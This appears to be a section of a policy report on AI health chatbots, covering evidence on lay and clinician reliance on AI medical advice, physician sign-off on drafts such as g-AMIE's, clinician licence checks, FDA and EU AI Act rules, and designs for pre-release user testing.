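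### Whether laypeople are better off without the advice

Laypeople notice some errors, especially crude ones about familiar symptoms, but they are much worse at judging answers about unfamiliar medical topics. This doesn't show that withholding advice would help them.

For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is a web search. In the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, people using their normal sources did at least as well as those using a chatbot. This supports some restriction on chatbots where people have a good public website and can see a doctor. However, the chatbots dated from 2024, and the trial had no group that went without any information.

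Withholding advice is harder to justify for people who use chatbots because they have no doctor or can't afford one. Telling them to see a doctor may leave them with no advice at all. In Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark, following the advice of even the worst AI system was safer than doing nothing, but this may not hold for everyday complaints.

A chatbot's advice can also compete with better advice from other people. In *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, Yarza Navarro-Schär describes another allegation in Scott Winters's lawsuit against OpenAI, that ChatGPT reinforced his decision to stay at home when people around him were urging him to go to hospital. If that is true, he would have done better without the chatbot, although he had other people to ask.

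People who know little medicine can still gain on average by deferring to an AI that is accurate enough, as laypeople did in the skin experiment. But the gains and harms may fall on different people. Most of ChatGPT Health's failures in the Mount Sinai emergencies involved asthma, so people with asthma could be worse off even if users did better on average.

A widely used chatbot can repeat the same mistake to everyone with the same symptoms, whereas a thousand doctors would probably make different mistakes. But a developer who finds a repeated error may be able to correct it for all users at once. Restricting some kinds of answer might therefore protect people better than restricting some kinds of user. For example, a public assistant could be much quicker to tell people to seek urgent care than to tell them that a symptom is harmless. Too many warnings would cause needless visits and teach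 people to ignore the assistant, so developers would have to test when it should warn them.

### Medical sign-off as a safeguard

Another option is to show patients AI advice only after a doctor has approved it. Some companies already offer versions of this. Fitt Insider's *Lotus Health AI Secures $41M for Free Primary Care* (2026) describes a free American service whose doctors review treatment plans and refill prescriptions for many patients, an approach it calls "one-to-many care".

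*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested sign-off by doctors in 60 simulated consultations. Actors playing patients typed their answers to g-AMIE, a Google system that asked about their symptoms but was not allowed to give a diagnosis or treatment plan. It then drafted a medical note and a message to the patient. An experienced primary care doctor could edit these, approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. For comparison, early-career doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job under the same restrictions. The overseeing doctors didn't know who or what had written each draft.

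| Author of the draft | Right diagnosis ranked first | Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | Overseer's edits improved the diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 82% | 93% | 7% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63% | 93% | 17% |
| Early-career doctors | 53% | 80% | 20% |

The overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. The system was already accurate, so the overseers had less to correct than in the human drafts. Some of the apparent harm may also come from differences of opinion between the overseers and the independent physicians who rated their edits. Overseers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis.

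Before signing off, the overseers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or misreported, and they often added tests or more urgent care. But the raters did not approve of the overseer's decision in half of g-AMIE's cases, usually because they thought the notes had not been properly edited. Overseeing g-AMIE took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, but the overseers said in interviews that reviewing was hard work.

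Whether a doctor's review of AI drafts reduces errors depends on how accurate the drafts are. Suppose a doctor corrects 60% of wrong drafts and introduces errors into 3% of correct ones. If ten drafts in 100 are wrong, the doctor leaves four of them wrong and adds errors to about three others, so review reduces the number of wrong drafts from ten to about seven. If only two in 100 are wrong, review raises the number from two to nearly four. At these rates, review reduces errors only when more than about 5% of drafts are wrong. Review could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if the errors the doctor corrects are dangerous and the ones the doctor introduces are trivial.

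The errors doctors miss may not be trivial, however. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts clinicians chose to use, a 60% reduction from 0.69. But a larger share of the errors in those drafts concerned clinical reasoning, such as failing to send a patient for more urgent care or to consider other diagnoses. Clinicians seem to have rejected drafts with obvious flaws more readily than those with subtle ones.

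Human review works much better when the reviewer knows what the text should contain. The review article *For the record* reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. People who review dictated notes can often tell what the speaker meant. A doctor who approves an AI's summary of a patient they have never met has only the transcript to compare it with. *For the record* also notes that omissions are particularly hard to spot.

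Sign-off also makes someone answerable to the patient. Rock Health's *Doctor Who?* points out that a physician who gave advice like that in the Winters case could face a malpractice claim, while it is unsettled who is responsible when a chatbot gives it. A doctor who could lose a lawsuit may check more carefully than a participant in a simulation. But legal responsibility can't make up for missing information or too little time.

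### How companies verify clinicians

A chatbot can't tell from a conversation whether its user is a doctor. A frightened parent who wants to know a dose can type "I'm a paediatric nurse", and a real nurse may not mention the job. Any restriction based on what users say about themselves therefore mostly affects people who are honest or don't know the restriction exists.

Companies can instead check a licence when someone signs up. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a free version for physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. Applicants give their National Provider Identifier, which American health providers use for billing, and an outside company verifies their licence. The potential audience is large, since Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* cites an American Medical Association survey in which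 81% of physicians used AI in their work.

OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare to hospitals and other organisations, which can manage their staff's access centrally, and offers ChatGPT Health to consumers. The clinicians' version includes searches of medical literature with detailed citations, ready-made prompts for clinical tasks, and help with referral letters and other documents. Clinicians can sign a privacy agreement that allows them to enter patients' health information. OpenAI makes them responsible for all care decisions and tells them to "independently verify information as appropriate".

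Most of these features concern sources, paperwork and privacy. OpenAI doesn't describe the clinicians' version as giving franker advice than the consumer versions, so its products don't closely match the policy of giving experts fuller advice. Citations should help clinicians check answers, but in experiments with laypeople, many didn't open the links.

A licence check keeps most impostors out, but it can't show that a user has the relevant expertise. A pharmacist asking about a drug interaction and a psychiatrist asking about a chest X-ray would both pass, though only the pharmacist is asking within their own field. The check also excludes some knowledgeable people, including registered nurses, foreign doctors and patients who have managed the same disease for decades. An assistant could ask clinicians for their specialty and give stronger warnings on questions outside it, although that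 too would depend partly on honest answers.

### American rules on decision-support software

American law already treats software for clinicians differently from software for patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), last revised on 29 January.

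The exemption has four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional's decisions without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

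Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, however well it explains those recommendations. A program that suggests a type of over-the-counter allergy drug to a professional can be exempt, but one that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes is a device. The FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some lower-risk devices, including some patient software.

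The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition about independent review by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data they used. The software should also show the professional which facts about the patient are relevant and which are missing. The FDA considers automation bias too, which it says includes following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It expects both errors to get worse when people are in a hurry. It doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions, because of this bias and because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the software's advice.

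The weakness of this approach is that users who are able to review a recommendation may not review it well. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis for recommendations, but it doesn't require this test for all exempt software. Its definition of a health care professional also includes social workers, dentists and physical therapists. The law therefore distinguishes people by licence, although the experiments suggest that skill at the specific task matters more.

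In January the FDA also relaxed its approach to software that offers a professional only one recommendation. It will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the change to the government's emphasis on deregulation. A single answer is quicker to read, and unlikely alternatives could distract a doctor. But if the single answer is wrong, the doctor sees no alternatives that might prompt them to reconsider.

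It is less clear whether consumer chatbots count as medical devices. The exemption for professional tools does not cover them, but software is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. A company can argue that it does not intend a general chatbot, which also writes poems and plans holidays, for such a purpose. That argument is harder to make for a product that connects to medical records. Rock Health reports that OpenAI presents ChatGPT Health as supporting professional care, not replacing it. Such a statement helps show what the company intends, but users may still ask the product what is wrong with them and whether they need a doctor.

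### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' limits, override them and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on them too much. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment.

These duties do not yet apply. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The law postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The compliance company Secure Privacy lists medical devices among these products and gives their original deadline as 2 August 2027. High-risk systems outside such products, including some used in hiring and education, have until 2 December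 2027.

Knowing about automation bias is unlikely to be enough for physicians to protect patients, since the Lahore physicians followed errors planted in the AI's advice despite their AI training. Warning lights on individual recommendations, like those the same researchers later tested, could help developers meet the duty.

As in the United States, a consumer chatbot's legal status in Europe depends largely on its intended purpose. A general chatbot does not become a medical device just because people describe their symptoms to it, so the oversight duty would usually not apply. The duty also suits hospitals, which can assign a trained person to oversee a system, better than patients using a chatbot alone at home. The rules on automation bias therefore mostly protect patients whose doctors use AI and do not cover most people who ask a chatbot themselves.

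### Testing assistants with real users before release

Bean and colleagues recommend that developers, policymakers and regulators test health assistants with real users before public release. In the Oxford press release *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), the researcher Adam Mahdi compares such tests to the clinical trials required for new medicines. Existing tests often measure only the assistants' answers. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI's physician advisers tested 6,924 conversations before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. This is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't show how often clinicians would follow the other 0.4% or ignore good advice.

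Developers could test their assistants with users fairly quickly, although a new model could replace the old one before the results arrive. The Oxford trial collected its data in less than eight weeks and paid each of its 1,298 participants £2.25, about £2,900 in total. The researchers' time must have cost far more, but the sums are small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Developers could repeat the test after major changes and use automated tests for minor ones. Automated tests alone wouldn't be enough, because neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how the Oxford participants would do.

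A good test would compare the assistant with what people would otherwise use, such as a search engine, and record what users decide to do. It would also report how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, because overall accuracy can hide deference to the assistant. At least some participants should see the advice before they make any decision, as people usually do at home.

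A test should report results separately for each group of likely users. For a public assistant, these might include people with little education, people with a long-term illness and people without a doctor. Yarza Navarro-Schär adds older people, who tend to need more health information, and notes that it is unclear whether they need different help in judging how much to trust the advice. A test of a clinicians' assistant should include doctors working both inside and outside their specialty. Each group also has to be large enough to give a reasonably precise estimate. If 60% of 200 people follow a piece of wrong advice, the true rate could plausibly be from 53% to 67%.

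Because current systems make few errors, testers would have to show people more errors than those people would see in everyday use. Testers could collect real errors from automated tests and then adjust the results for how rarely each error occurs. Suppose a particular error occurs in two of every 1,000 answers, and 60% of laypeople and 30% of clinicians follow it in the test. On average, the error would mislead 1.2 laypeople or 0.6 clinicians per 1,000 answers. This assumes that people would be as alert in everyday use as in the test.

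Finally, the test should weight mistakes by severity. Bean and colleagues reported overestimates and underestimates of urgency separately because the two have different consequences. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 people deciding whether to seek care have an emergency, and the other 950 have a minor complaint they could treat at home.

| | Web search | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People with an emergency who stay at home | 20 | 25 |
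| People with a minor complaint who see a doctor | 300 | 150 |
| Correct decisions | 68% | 82.5% |
| Total harm if a missed emergency counts as 50 needless visits | 1,300 | 1,400 |

The chatbot's users make far fewer mistakes but suffer slightly more harm, because five more of them stay at home with an emergency. If a missed emergency counted as fewer than 30 needless visits, the chatbot would score better. Testers should therefore choose the weights before they see the results, and publish both the weights and the unweighted numbers. Doctors and patients may disagree about the right weights, and a health service with long queues may give more weight to needless visits than a patient with chest pain does.

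Participants given invented symptoms don't feel the fear of a real illness or face the consequences of acting on advice. Bean and colleagues suggest moving to more realistic tests once an assistant succeeds with written scenarios. The next stage could involve people with real but minor complaints, with a clinician reading the conversations and ready to step in. Researchers could later find out whether participants sought care and what was wrong with them.
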